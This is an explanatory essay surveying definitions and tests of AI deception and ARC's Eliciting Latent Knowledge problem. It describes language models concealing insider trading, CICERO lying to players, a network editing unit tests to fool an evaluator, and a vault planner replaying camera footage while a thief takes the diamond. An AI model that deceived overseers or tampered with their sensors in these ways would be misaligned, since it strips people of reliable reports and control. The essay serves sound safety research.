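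In the second game, *S* sees a number, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and sends *T* a report. *T* then bets on the number. *S* usually gains when *T* bets correctly, but in one game in ten it gains more if *T* bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2), and *S* can tell which games these are. *S* can either always report the true number or report the next number up only in those games. Either way, *T* should bet on whatever *S* reports, because the report is true at least 90% of the time. If the designer deletes the arrow from *S*'s report to *T*'s decision, *S* can't affect its own reward and *T* has to guess, so neither agent learns anything.

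Shielding lets *S* influence *T* but restricts which policies *S* can adopt. Training starts with a policy known to be safe. When the learner finds a better one, the program checks it for deception, using the current policy as the reference. If the program finds no deception, the learner adopts the new policy, which becomes the next reference.

| Training method | War game | Number game |
|---|---|---|
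| No mitigation | Deceptive, highest score | Deceptive, highest score |
| Path-specific objectives | Not deceptive, best honest score | Not deceptive, learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | Not deceptive, best honest score | Not deceptive, best honest score |

Sahbane and colleagues present these results as a proof of concept. Both games have a single round, *T*'s policy never changes, and the best policies can be worked out by hand. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from, and nobody knows whether it reliably finds good safe policies in harder problems.

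The number game also shows when the belief test works. Suppose the number is 0 and *S* reports 1 because a wrong bet would pay it more. *T* then believes that the number is 1. *S* is not acting as though the number is 1, because it would have reported 2 if it had seen a 1. It reports 1 only after seeing a 0, so the test correctly identifies *S*'s belief that the number is 0. The test works on a liar whose lie varies with the facts, as it does here, but not on one who would tell the same lie whatever the facts were, as in the war game.

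### Where the clauses go wrong

Starace and colleagues change the clause about *S*'s belief when they adapt the definition to algorithms. They require that the algorithm not operate as though the proposition is true, and that it would behave differently if the proposition were true. The liar in the number game meets this condition. *S* in the war game does not, because a strong *S* would defend too, so the change excludes the standard example of deception under the original definition.

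The original wording has the opposite problem, because *S* can satisfy it just by having no belief. If a reviewer network never examines a program but outputs "The program is correct" to get it released, the network meets this clause. It would also meet the belief condition in Arnold Isenberg's definition of lying, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A supervisor might prefer this wording, since she has no reason to trust an unfounded report.

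But the behavioural test also classifies some sincere speakers as deceptive. Suppose the network does examine the program, wrongly concludes that it is sound, and outputs "The program is correct" to get it released, but would have output the same sentence if it had found a bug. By the test, the network doesn't believe the program is correct, because its output would have been the same either way, so its honest mistake counts as deception.

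Another problem is that the intention clause concerns *T*'s decision rather than *T*'s belief. The diagram has nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities, but none for beliefs that *S* could intend to influence. Suppose the supervisor already believes, wrongly, that the program handles leap years, and would not release it otherwise. A network with no belief about leap years persuades her to release the program by truthfully reporting that it is fast. All three clauses hold, so by this definition the network has deceived her about leap years, although it neither caused her mistake nor exploited it.

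Starace and colleagues avoid this result by requiring that the algorithm cause the target to accept the false proposition. Even then, the false belief could be a side effect of getting the decision, just as the destruction of Alice's car was a side effect of getting the insurance money.

The definition also doesn't cover some lies. If the network lies about the tests after the supervisor has released the program and has nothing left to decide, the lie can't cause a decision, so it doesn't count as deception.

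### Applying the definition to a language model

The designer of a toy game specifies the diagram, the utilities and the reference policy, but nobody has specified these for a language model. It is unclear what utility a model has, if any, and there is no obvious reference policy to compare its behavior with.

Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural version of intention that doesn't require knowing the utilities. An experimenter fixes an outcome and watches whether the agent's policy changes. If it does, the agent intended that outcome. They prove that this agrees with their original definition if the agent is robustly capable, meaning that it acts optimally under every change to its environment that the test considers, and if it switches policies only when this gives it strictly more utility. Without the second condition, an agent indifferent between two policies could switch for no reason,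 and its switch would falsely indicate intention.

Ward and colleagues applied the test to networks that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. One network was trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the coin was placed right in front of it, the network ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running there. Another network was trained with the coin in many different places. It stopped running to the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to collect the coin. The full definition also requires checking every minimal set of outcomes that includes collecting the coin, which they say is infeasible in practice.

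They also tested OpenAI's GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 advised calling for emergency help instead of self-treating. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. According to the test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance.

The test also gave a wrong result when GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user how to make explosives. A more likely explanation is that the added sentence, which was meant to fix an outcome, also gave the model new information by making the subject of the text obvious.

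Testing belief by editing the prompt has the same weakness. An investigator might add "this program has a bug" to see whether a network would have answered differently if it had observed a bug. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that changes in context easily modify a language model's beliefs, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The new answer may therefore show how the network plays a reviewer in a story about a bug rather than what it would do if it found one.

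Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested whether a model's answers depend on what the listener already knows. Two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trader who had acted on an inside tip. Shkolnikov asked each model whether the trader had received non-public information. The manager reading the answer knew nothing about the source of the trade in one condition and had already seen the tip in the other. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the concealing answer before it picked one.

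With no money at stake, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen when the manager did not know about the tip than when she did. Since the answer could mislead her only if she did not know, this is evidence that misleading her was part of the reason for concealment. But the effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, and only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. A robustly capable agent that switched only for a strict gain would not be so sensitive to wording.

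Another of these experiments suggests that a goal stated in the prompt is a poor guide to a model's utility. Shkolnikov told the trader to maximise quarterly returns. With positively framed questions, this increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the profits from the trade. The preference also increased by 3 points when concealment forfeited those profits, although an agent that wanted to maximise returns should have become less inclined to conceal. Qwen's preference increased by 9 points in the first case and 4 in the second. Shkolnikov calls this comparison exploratory because the models did poorly on checks of whether they had represented the payoffs correctly.

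### Definitions that leave out the speaker's mind

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception by its effects, as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. The definition does not require the system to have beliefs or goals, because it is controversial whether AI systems have them, whereas people can easily observe the false beliefs that a system causes.

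One of their examples is CICERO, Meta's AI system for playing the alliance-building board game *Diplomacy*. During one game, a technical failure took CICERO offline for ten minutes, and when another player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Under this definition, we can call the reply deceptive without knowing whether CICERO had any beliefs, if the reply is part of a pattern of misleading players that helps it win. *S* in the war game is also deceptive, since whenever it is weak, it leaves *T* with a false belief to avoid an attack.

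The definition also covers some sincere mistakes. Language models often repeat misconceptions from their training text, such as the idea that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. Park and colleagues count this as deception because these models learned to imitate text, not to say what is true. But a network that believed the misconception would be sincere in repeating it.

Shkolnikov considers the definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse for explaining why a system misled someone. Shkolnikov's example of misleading behaviour without deceit is a system that flips two coins. One decides whether it trades on inside information, and the other decides whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time it trades and does not admit it. Someone who saw only those runs might call the system deceitful, but the effect on the user has no influence on the coins. The causal-game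 definition correctly classifies the system as not deceptive, because the coins would land the same way whatever outcome was guaranteed, so the system does not intend anything.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *AI Deception*, take their definition from the study of animal signals. According to the survey's summary, a signal is deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs in a receiver that change the receiver's behaviour to the signaller's advantage.

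In the war game, a weak *S* defends, *T* acts on the false belief that *S* is strong, and *S* earns 2 instead of the 1 it would have earned by retreating. This counts as deception, although one might object that *S* did not induce the belief, because *T* already had credence 0.9 that *S* was strong. When *S* is strong, *T*'s belief is true and there is no deception. We can reach these verdicts without knowing what *S* believes about its own type, which the behavioural test could not identify.

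The formal definition in the body of the survey instead requires the receiver's belief to diverge from the signaller's, and it allows the receiver's belief to be true. Whether a signal is deceptive therefore depends again on what the signaller believes. Under the behavioural test, *S* has no belief about its own type, so *T*'s belief cannot diverge from it. Under the formal definition, Ibbieta, the prisoner in Sartre's story, would also count as a deceiver if he stood to benefit, because his interrogators came to believe something that he did not.

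The version in the summary has the practical advantages of needing no reference policy for the signaller and covering strategic silence. It also allows the receiver to be an evaluation program as well as a person, so a network that edits unit tests to pass them can count as deceiving the evaluator. But someone still has to decide what benefits the signaller. For language models, Chen and colleagues suggest continued use and positive evaluations, which a network may not be pursuing.

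The formal definition can count a lucky error as deception, such as a made-up citation that happens to impress a user, because the signaller needs to benefit only once. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases by adding three signs of strategic behaviour. The signal becomes more likely as its benefit to the signaller increases, it recurs in similar contexts, and controlled interventions show that it affects the receiver's beliefs and actions in ways that benefit the signaller. The coin-flipping system fails this test because it is equally likely to make a false report whether or not it benefits. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some "bullshit", meaning output produced without regard for the truth, may still satisfy their causal criteria.

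Some honest mistakes also satisfy the definition in the summary. Suppose *S* in the war game follows the honest policy but relies on a scout who regularly reports that *S* is strong when it is weak. *S* believes the scout and defends, so *T* does not attack. This is deception under the summary's definition, because *S* benefits from a false belief that its action systematically induces. The causal-game definition excludes this case because *S* believes that it is strong. It would have retreated if it had observed that it was weak.

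The marks of strategic behaviour would exclude this case if the scout's errors were unrelated to their benefit to *S*. But training could make a network's false beliefs depend on what benefits it. For example, supervisors' approval might train a code reviewer to sincerely overrate the programs they most want to release. Its favourable reports would be honest, even though they would recur, become more likely as the reward for them increased, and change the supervisors' decisions to its benefit. Another network might give the same reports while knowing that the programs had bugs, and an investigator could distinguish the two only by finding out what each believed about the programs.

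## Eliciting latent knowledge as a worst-case problem

If developers could train a network to disclose whatever it had worked out about a program, the supervisor would not have to guess whether its favourable report was sincere. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) looked for a way to do this in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. By latent knowledge they mean facts that a network has worked out but that people cannot observe. They start from a situation in which a network plainly knows something that people cannot see, rather than from a definition of belief or honesty. They then ask how to train the network to tell people what it knows, whatever its internal workings turn out to be.

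### The vault and its camera

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but does not know how to operate the machinery, so an AI system does it. One part of the system, a network called the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault takes those actions. A planner then searches through many sequences and picks the one whose forecast video people would rate best.

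People can follow the simple sequences, such as closing a door, but not the long ones, so they judge those only by the video.

Suppose a thief is approaching and the planner is comparing two plans. The first locks the thief out of the vault, and the predictor gives it a 95% chance of working. The second makes the camera replay old footage, and the predictor gives the diamond only a 10% chance of still being there afterwards. The forecast video shows a safe diamond 95% of the time under the first plan and every time under the second, so a planner that ranks plans by their videos will choose the replay, although it has no preference for theft.

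The owner could install more cameras or ask people to study the videos more closely. Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors are a sensible precaution but do not want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable planner might find actions that fool every sensor. They also don't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. People could instead avoid building systems that choose plans they cannot follow, but such systems may prove very effective, and then someone would probably build one anyway.

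Their alternative is to ask the predictor. It seems to know about the replay, because it correctly predicts that the video will show a quiet room while a thief is walking through it. It could hardly do so unless its computation somehow reflected the state of the camera. If the owner could learn from the predictor whether the video shows what is happening in the room, she could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

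### Adding a reporter

Christiano and colleagues picture the predictor as first inferring what is happening and then turning the result into a video. They add a second output, the reporter, which uses what the predictor inferred to answer questions in ordinary language.

The obvious way to train the reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the baseline, is to use only questions that people can answer with confidence. For instance, developers could let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can tell what happened from the video and the actions. The weak AI might sometimes tamper with the camera, but so crudely that anyone would notice. The developers would hope that the reporter also answers honestly when a stronger planner does something that people can't follow. Christiano and colleagues find this hope plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to understand the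 situation to forecast the video, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" examines how the baseline could fail by describing one way the predictor might work, called a test case. In this test case, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for each variable that gives its probabilities given the values of the variables pointing to it. A causal influence diagram with no decisions or utilities is a network of this kind. The variables could be as detailed as the voltage on a wire or as general as whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor sets the video so far and the actions to their actual values, works out the probabilities of everything else, and uses these to predict the next part of the video.

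The people who label the training cases also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. They see the video so far, the actions and the video that resulted, and infer the rest.

In this test case, it is clear what an honest reporter should do. Each variable in a person's Bayes net should correspond to some function of the variables in the predictor's net. For example, a person might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space. An honest reporter would search those points for the diamond and translate its position into the person's terms. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

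Another reporter, called the human simulator, could take only the actions and the two parts of the video from the predictor and work out what a person would conclude from them. It ignores everything else the predictor has inferred about the room.

Suppose a person who cannot follow the vault's commands thinks there is a 90% chance that the diamond will stay, a 9% chance that a thief will take it in view of the camera, and a 1% chance that a thief will take it and fake the video. If she then sees a video of the diamond, she can rule out an open theft, so her credence that the diamond is there becomes 0.90/0.91, or about 0.99. For the replay plan, the human simulator reports this 0.99, while the direct translator reports the predictor's own probability, 0.1. For locking the thief out, the human simulator reports about 0.94 and the direct translator 0.95. If the planner ranks plans by the direct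 translator's answers, it locks the thief out. If it uses the human simulator's answers, it chooses the replay, as it did without a reporter.

### Equal scores in training

The table shows how both reporters would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?" in four training cases and one later case.

| Case | Video shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
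| Training: nobody comes | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: the vault locks a thief out | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Training: a thief tapes a photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | Crooked photograph | No | No | No |
| Later: the camera replays old footage while a thief takes the diamond | Diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) |

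If the training loss is the share of answers that differ from the person's, both reporters have a loss of 0 out of 4. Ten thousand more cases of the same kind would leave both at zero, so the loss does not favor either reporter. Training produces whichever kind of computation it happens to find first, and Christiano and colleagues say that it is not obvious which one that will be.

Adding the replay case to the training data would make the training loss favor the human simulator. The person would label the case "Yes" because the video fools her, so the direct translator would have a loss of 1 out of 5 while the human simulator's loss stayed at zero. Any labelling mistake has this effect, because the human simulator reproduces the mistake and the direct translator doesn't.

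Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside. They think developers could make them rare, for example by penalising only answers that people confidently judge to be wrong, or by training another AI to point out how a person might have misjudged a case. More importantly, the baseline could produce the human simulator even if people never made a mistake. A method that favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect would probably also tolerate a few errors.

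### One plausible failure is enough

Christiano and colleagues have not shown that the baseline would produce the human simulator, only that it could. They reject it anyway, because they want a training strategy that works in the worst case. One can write this standard as

$$\text{accept } T \text{ only if, for every plausible case } w, \; T \text{ produces an honest reporter in } w$$

where *T* is a training strategy and *w* specifies how the predictor works inside and how people reason. One plausible *w* that might end in a dishonest reporter is enough to reject *T*, however unlikely that case is.

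They adopt this standard because they fear that a strategy suited to AI systems of roughly human ability could stop working soon after systems pass that level, with little warning and little time to develop another. One example is a method that depends on people being able to catch the system out. They also argue that worst-case research can be quicker, because a researcher can find a flaw in a strategy by thinking about a very simple imaginary predictor, without waiting for an experiment. They report that Christiano puts the chance that the worst-case problem has a solution at perhaps 50%.

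An entrant in ARC's contest for solutions objected to the worst-case standard in a review beneath ARC's announcement of the report, finding it strange to discard a proposal because of a single counterexample. The reviewer would rather rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of a bad outcome. This is reasonable advice for a developer who has to choose among imperfect methods now. Christiano and colleagues would do something similar if someone handed them a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. But ranking proposals by probability requires some idea of how likely future networks are to work in particular ways, and nobody has reliable figures for that. The worst-case standard also suits a statement of honesty better, since the statement has to hold for every input in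 its range, including the few on which a planner has found a way to fool the camera.

### Is a Bayes net too simple?

Real networks are unlikely to reason with one large Bayes net. They might use rules of thumb, several models for different situations, or methods nobody has thought of. So why should a failure in the Bayes net case count against a training strategy?

Christiano and colleagues accept the premise. They reply that the test case is logically consistent and physically possible, so a strategy meant to work however the predictor works must work there too. They also expect that a messy predictor would sometimes do something like inference in a Bayes net. They think it would be odd for a strategy to produce honest reporters for complicated predictors but not for simple ones, since it is easier to say what an honest reporter should do in the simple case.

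Christiano makes a related argument in an earlier post, *My research methodology*. He had not seen any proposal that works because a network is complicated. A method may need a network to have some property, such as neurons whose behaviour is easy to interpret. In a larger and messier network, it is more likely that some part has this property but less likely that every part does. He finds it more plausible that a method could work for simple reasoning and fail for complex reasoning. Researchers would discover that failure when they moved on to harder cases.

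The messiness of realistic networks might still delay the problem. As a caricature, Christiano and colleagues suppose that a method works as long as the predictor's Bayes net has fewer than a billion parameters. The method might then keep working for a realistic network of up to a trillion parameters, because most of those parameters would not belong to any single model of the world.

The reply is a good reason to reject a strategy that is meant to work in every case, but it does not show that the baseline would fail for any network that developers are likely to train. Passing the Bayes net test would not guarantee that a strategy is safe for real networks. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the announcement of the contest, calls Bayes nets "just one test case" and mentions another, in which the predictor makes deductions from premises that a neural network generates.

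### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues organise their research as a game between a builder, who proposes training strategies, and a breaker, who looks for ways they could fail. In the round described above, the builder proposed training on questions that people can answer. The breaker proposed a test case in which the predictor and the people use different Bayes nets. The builder described the reporter that training should produce, the direct translator, and the breaker described a bad reporter that it could produce instead, the human simulator.

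The builder may then argue that the breaker's story is implausible, for example by asking for more details until a contradiction appears. If the argument succeeds, the breaker needs another test case, and if it fails, the builder needs another strategy. In later rounds of the report, the builder tries richer training data and penalties on certain kinds of reporter, and the breaker finds a counterexample each time.

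In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a story that failed in this way. He had imagined a system that predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom, which is impossible because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He then repaired the story by supposing only that the system's model was more detailed than the one people use, or alien to them.

To win, the breaker has to argue that the reporter's answer was clearly wrong, and that the model understood the question and knew the answer was wrong. The best evidence of this knowledge is that the model correctly forecasts the visible consequences of an event while the reporter denies that the event took place. Christiano and colleagues also ignore some failures that they expect ordinary training techniques to prevent, such as a reporter that answers every question correctly until 2022 and then says "banana".

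Both players may leave details vague as long as they could fill them in if asked. To show that the details can be filled in, Christiano and colleagues write out the two reporters in outline code for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor keeps track of individual cells. People see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as the glider, a group of five live cells that moves diagonally. If someone asks whether a glider is at a certain place, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which those five cells appear there. The human simulator converts the histories into counts and works out what a person would infer from the counts.

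The human simulator and the direct translator can disagree even in this small world. Suppose a block contains only a motionless group of five cells. The count is five, the same as when the moving object crosses the block, so a person might well think the object was there. The human simulator would report that guess, while the direct translator would answer that the object was not there.

The game covers only the cases that the players have thought of, whereas a theorem would prove something about every member of a defined set of predictors and training strategies, as Friedl and colleagues later did for a version of the same difficulty. If the builder wins, nobody has found a plausible failure despite trying hard, but an overlooked case could still refute the strategy. If the breaker wins, the result is as firm as the players' agreement that the story is plausible and that the reporter knew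 better. Christiano and colleagues say they use the game much as theoretical fields use proof and empirical fields use experiment.

Christiano hopes at best for convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible way for the method to go wrong. He does not expect the game to end in a literal proof of safety, and he concedes that the problem statement is "incredibly imprecise", since nobody has defined what makes a story plausible. ARC's contest offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies that would force the breaker to come up with a new counterexample. ARC also warned entrants that the rules "aren't fully precise" and that it would award the prizes at its own discretion. ARC later described a more quantitative plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

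### What the predictor has to know

An appendix to the 2021 report states the problem more precisely. Let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights θ and let $\mathcal{L}$ be its training loss, which for the predictor measures how badly it forecasts videos. A solution must be a modified network $M^+_\theta$ that does everything the original does and can also answer a question *Q*. Training it should take about as much computation as training the original, and the trained version must meet three conditions.

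1. It runs in a similar time to the original.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is similar to the original's.
3. When someone asks it *Q*, it does not give an answer *A* that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer *A′*.

The limits on computation, running time and loss matter because developers might otherwise prefer the version that can't answer questions. Anyone can check these limits by measurement. The condition on answers depends on the word "knows". Christiano and colleagues do not define it, but they list signs that together make it very likely that a model knew better. The table applies these signs to the replay plan, where the reporter has answered "Yes" to the question "Is the camera showing what is happening in the room?"

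| Sign that the model knew better | In the replay case |
|---|---|
| The question is unambiguously about something in the world | It is about whether the video is live |
| The two answers are very different | "Yes" and "No" |
| The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand | A replay will not show a thief who walks in |
| The model understands how people use the relevant words | It can predict what people would say about replayed footage in hypothetical cases |
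| The fact matters to the training loss | The best forecast depends on whether the video is live |
| Some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact and thereby lowers the loss | A variable in the predictor's Bayes net records the state of the camera |
| On this input, the model's output earns a lower loss than it would if the other answer were right | The forecast of a quiet room would be wrong if the video were live |

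These signs locate the model's knowledge in a computation that it uses for something other than answering the question. An investigator therefore does not have to infer the network's beliefs from the statements whose honesty is in doubt. Even if the human simulator always denies the replay, the success of the forecast is still evidence that the predictor has taken the replay into account.

The evidence is weaker for facts that don't affect the forecast. Once the camera is replaying old footage, the video will show the diamond whether or not the thief takes it. The predictor may well have worked out that the diamond is gone, but its forecast would have been just as good if it had not, so the last sign is missing for the question "Is the diamond in the room?" An owner who wants to rely on these signs would do better to ask about the camera.

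Christiano and colleagues do not claim that knowledge requires all of these signs, and they do not know how to test for them in an arbitrary network. Until someone solves the problem, they write, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They defend this by noting that every strategy so far has failed in cases where the model clearly had the knowledge. That is a good reason to keep rejecting strategies without a definition of knowledge. Accepting a strategy would be harder, because the judges would have to be confident that they had not overlooked some less obvious kind of knowledge.

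The third condition would also be difficult to check for a single trained network. In the Bayes net case, an investigator could compute the direct translator's answer and compare it with the reporter's. For a real network, she would have to find the feature that tracks the state of the camera, and the appendix gives no procedure for that.

### Narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to what they call narrow elicitation, which requires correct answers only to questions that people already understand, and only where the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who knew what had happened. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with it, the diamond is clearly not in the room. If someone replaces its atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years, the right answer is unclear, so neither answer counts as a failure.

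How an event came about can matter more than what to call it. Suppose someone replaces a chair with an identical one, and another person then asks why the chair looks the same as before. People can disagree about what makes something the same chair, but it would be plainly wrong to answer that nothing has happened to it.

The restriction permits some large omissions. In one of the paper's examples, tiny machines in Bob's brain cause him to say "7" when a friend asks him for a random number. A reporter may attribute this to chance, because the friend has no better explanation for the machines to contradict. But if the machines make him say "Paris" when she asks for the capital of France, a reporter that says he learned it at school is clearly wrong, because she has that explanation in mind and it is false.

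Christiano, Cotra and Xu think there is a good chance that answers to narrow questions would be enough to use powerful AI safely. If people can find out whether they are really safe or only look safe on camera, they can leave harder questions about what they want to their later, wiser selves.

Manipulation is a hard case for this argument. Suppose a marketer who wants to fill the world with paperclips shows a woman a ten-second advertisement that leads her, five years later, to devote her life to making them. No narrow question would reveal anything wrong along the way. Christiano and colleagues suggest having the AI compare her with versions of herself who had seen other advertisements, almost none of whom would care about paperclips. They call this their current best guess and say it needs much more work.

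Christiano and colleagues also avoid questions about the AI itself. They want to elicit facts about the outside world, not about what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying", and they see this as an advantage. People understand what it means for a camera not to show what is in front of it and can label simple examples, but they couldn't label answers to "Are you lying?" without first settling what lying is for a network. Christiano and colleagues list the definition of honesty among the problems they are not trying to solve. The owner of the vault doesn't need a definition, since she can reject the replay plan as soon as she learns that the video is false, whatever the system's motives. A solution to the narrow problem would therefore give her honest answers about cameras and diamonds, but no assurance about how the system would answer questions about its own intentions.

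## Attempts to single out the honest reporter

The owner of the vault wants the direct translator, which reports what the predictor has inferred. The human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude, gives the same answers in every case that people can label correctly. Developers therefore need either correct labels for cases where the two disagree or a basis other than the answers for choosing between them. Christiano and colleagues tried both approaches.

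### Labels from better-informed people

The person who tampers with a camera knows more about it than the person watching the video. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. An operator trying to fool a colleague considers weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. The colleague checks 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that imitates the colleague gets this case wrong, but the direct translator gets it right.

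Unfortunately, a reporter that imitates a more thorough colleague also answers correctly. A person could think of the operator's trick, so someone who checked all hundred weaknesses would find it. In training, this reporter errs only when the predictor misses the trick, and the direct translator errs then too. The imitating reporter fails later, when the planner exploits some fact about transistors that no person knows and corrupts the camera's memory with commands that look harmless.

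Developers could try to teach people such facts, using AI assistants that propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, but object that research people can follow step by step may need far more computation to reach the same knowledge than training, which adjusts the predictor's weights in whatever way improves its forecasts. Their example is AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold. A system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might need much more computation to train. Since a solution must not take much more computation than training the original network, the assistants will leave some facts unexplained. A reporter that simulates a person who has learned everything the assistants can teach will therefore miss any tampering that depends on those facts.

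In a third proposal, imitative generalisation, a program, rather than people, searches through possible changes to a person's model of the world and keeps the change that lets people make the best forecasts. People then label cases using the improved model. But the best model for forecasting the video may have no variable for a diamond or a robber, so someone who adopted it could say what the camera will show but not whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch, and the task of matching the model's concepts to people's ontology identification.

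### When nothing in the model stands for the diamond

The easy case is the predictor that records what is at each point in space, paired with a person who thinks in categories such as "inside the SmartVault" and "out of the country". If *s*(*x*) is what the predictor has at point *x*, and *c* assigns each point to one of the person's categories, the honest answer is

$$c(x^*), \quad \text{where } s(x^*) = \text{diamond}$$

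The concepts differ, but both are about places, so people can check *c* without knowing anything else about the predictor.

A hard case is a predictor that has no variables for places or objects and forecasts the video from two numbers, *a* and *b*. Each combines traces of many things, such as the guards' movements, the temperature of the camera and the traffic outside, in proportions that match no human concept. A theft usually changes both numbers. In every labelled case, both are positive if the diamond is in the room and negative if it is not. A reporter would therefore fit every label if it answered "yes" when *a* is positive, when *b* is positive, or when their sum is positive. In a new case with *a* = 2 and *b* = −3, these three reporters would answer "yes", "no" and "no".

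There is a fact about whether the diamond is in the room, but honesty concerns what the model believes. An investigator could know both numbers exactly, and how each affects the forecast, yet have no reason to call either one the model's belief about the diamond. She could pick whichever function of the two is most often right, but then any quantity that happened to correlate with a fact would count as a belief about it. She could also say that the model has no belief about the diamond and should honestly decline to answer, which is consistent but doesn't help the owner decide what to do.

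Training might produce the wrong reporter, and the right reporter isn't defined until someone specifies the belief function for such a predictor. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorems by assuming that the agent and the questioner share a set of variables.

Christiano and colleagues believe that there should be a correct reporter even in unfamiliar cases. They imagine aliens handing us the code of a simulation that contains our world, along with a program that turns it into video. Working out the rules from scratch might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but by watching the simulation run we might recognise within a few years which parts were people and chairs. They don't regard this as a solution, because they want to describe how people would recognise the right match for any model. They worry most about models whose inner workings fit no description people would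 recognise as concepts, rather than tidy cases such as atoms and solid objects.

The person's concept can also be the defective one. Suppose people think that miasma causes flu, while the model tracks viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the model to say that miasma was present, because the word refers to whatever usually causes such outbreaks. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, they would want the model to say that miasma was absent, even though people would still infer it. They grant that making this distinction precise is a problem for philosophy and not for machine learning.

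### Penalties on the wrong kind of reporter

When two networks fit the data equally well, developers can choose between them by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on labelled questions} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have the same loss on the questions, so any positive λ favours the reporter with the lower penalty.

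The first candidate is a penalty on complexity, meaning the amount of information needed to specify the reporter. The human simulator has to include a person's whole model of the world, while the direct translator only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms, which seems to take less information.

The direct translator is smaller than the human simulator only if its definitions of objects are short. In the Game of Life example, people recognise five kinds of object, each with 3 to 13 live cells. The direct translator has to store the pattern of every object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator stores the rules by which people expect objects to behave, and these grow more slowly. Suppose, for example, that each cell in a pattern takes one number to store and that the rules take 1,000 numbers however large the objects are. The direct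 translator is then smaller only if the patterns contain fewer than 1,000 cells in total.

| Cells in each object | Direct translator (five patterns) | Human simulator | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 1,000 | Direct translator |
| 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Equal |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 | Human simulator |

Developers could train a separate reporter for each kind of object. A translator for gliders alone would need one pattern, while the simulator would still need all the rules. With these figures, the simulator becomes simpler than the translator at 1,000 cells instead of 200, so narrowing the question only delays the problem. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physical world doesn't have endless layers of detail, but they think translation may already be complex for existing networks.

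A penalty on computation time has a better chance of favoring the direct translator. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to infer causes from the video, whereas the direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. But the predictor might have 10 trillion variables, and reading even a small fraction of them could take longer than simulating a person's thoughts about an ordinary scene. Harder questions would not necessarily help, since some would be too hard for both reporters. Neither could read an encrypted message in the scene, for example. Developers would need training questions that require much more computation from the simulator than from the translator, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether developers could find enough of them.

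Developers could also penalize the reporter for all the computation the predictor used to produce the results the reporter reads. The predictor works out events roughly in order, and the video comes last. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and much later the screen rips. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out the rip, because that is when a person would change her mind. The human simulator would therefore receive the larger penalty.

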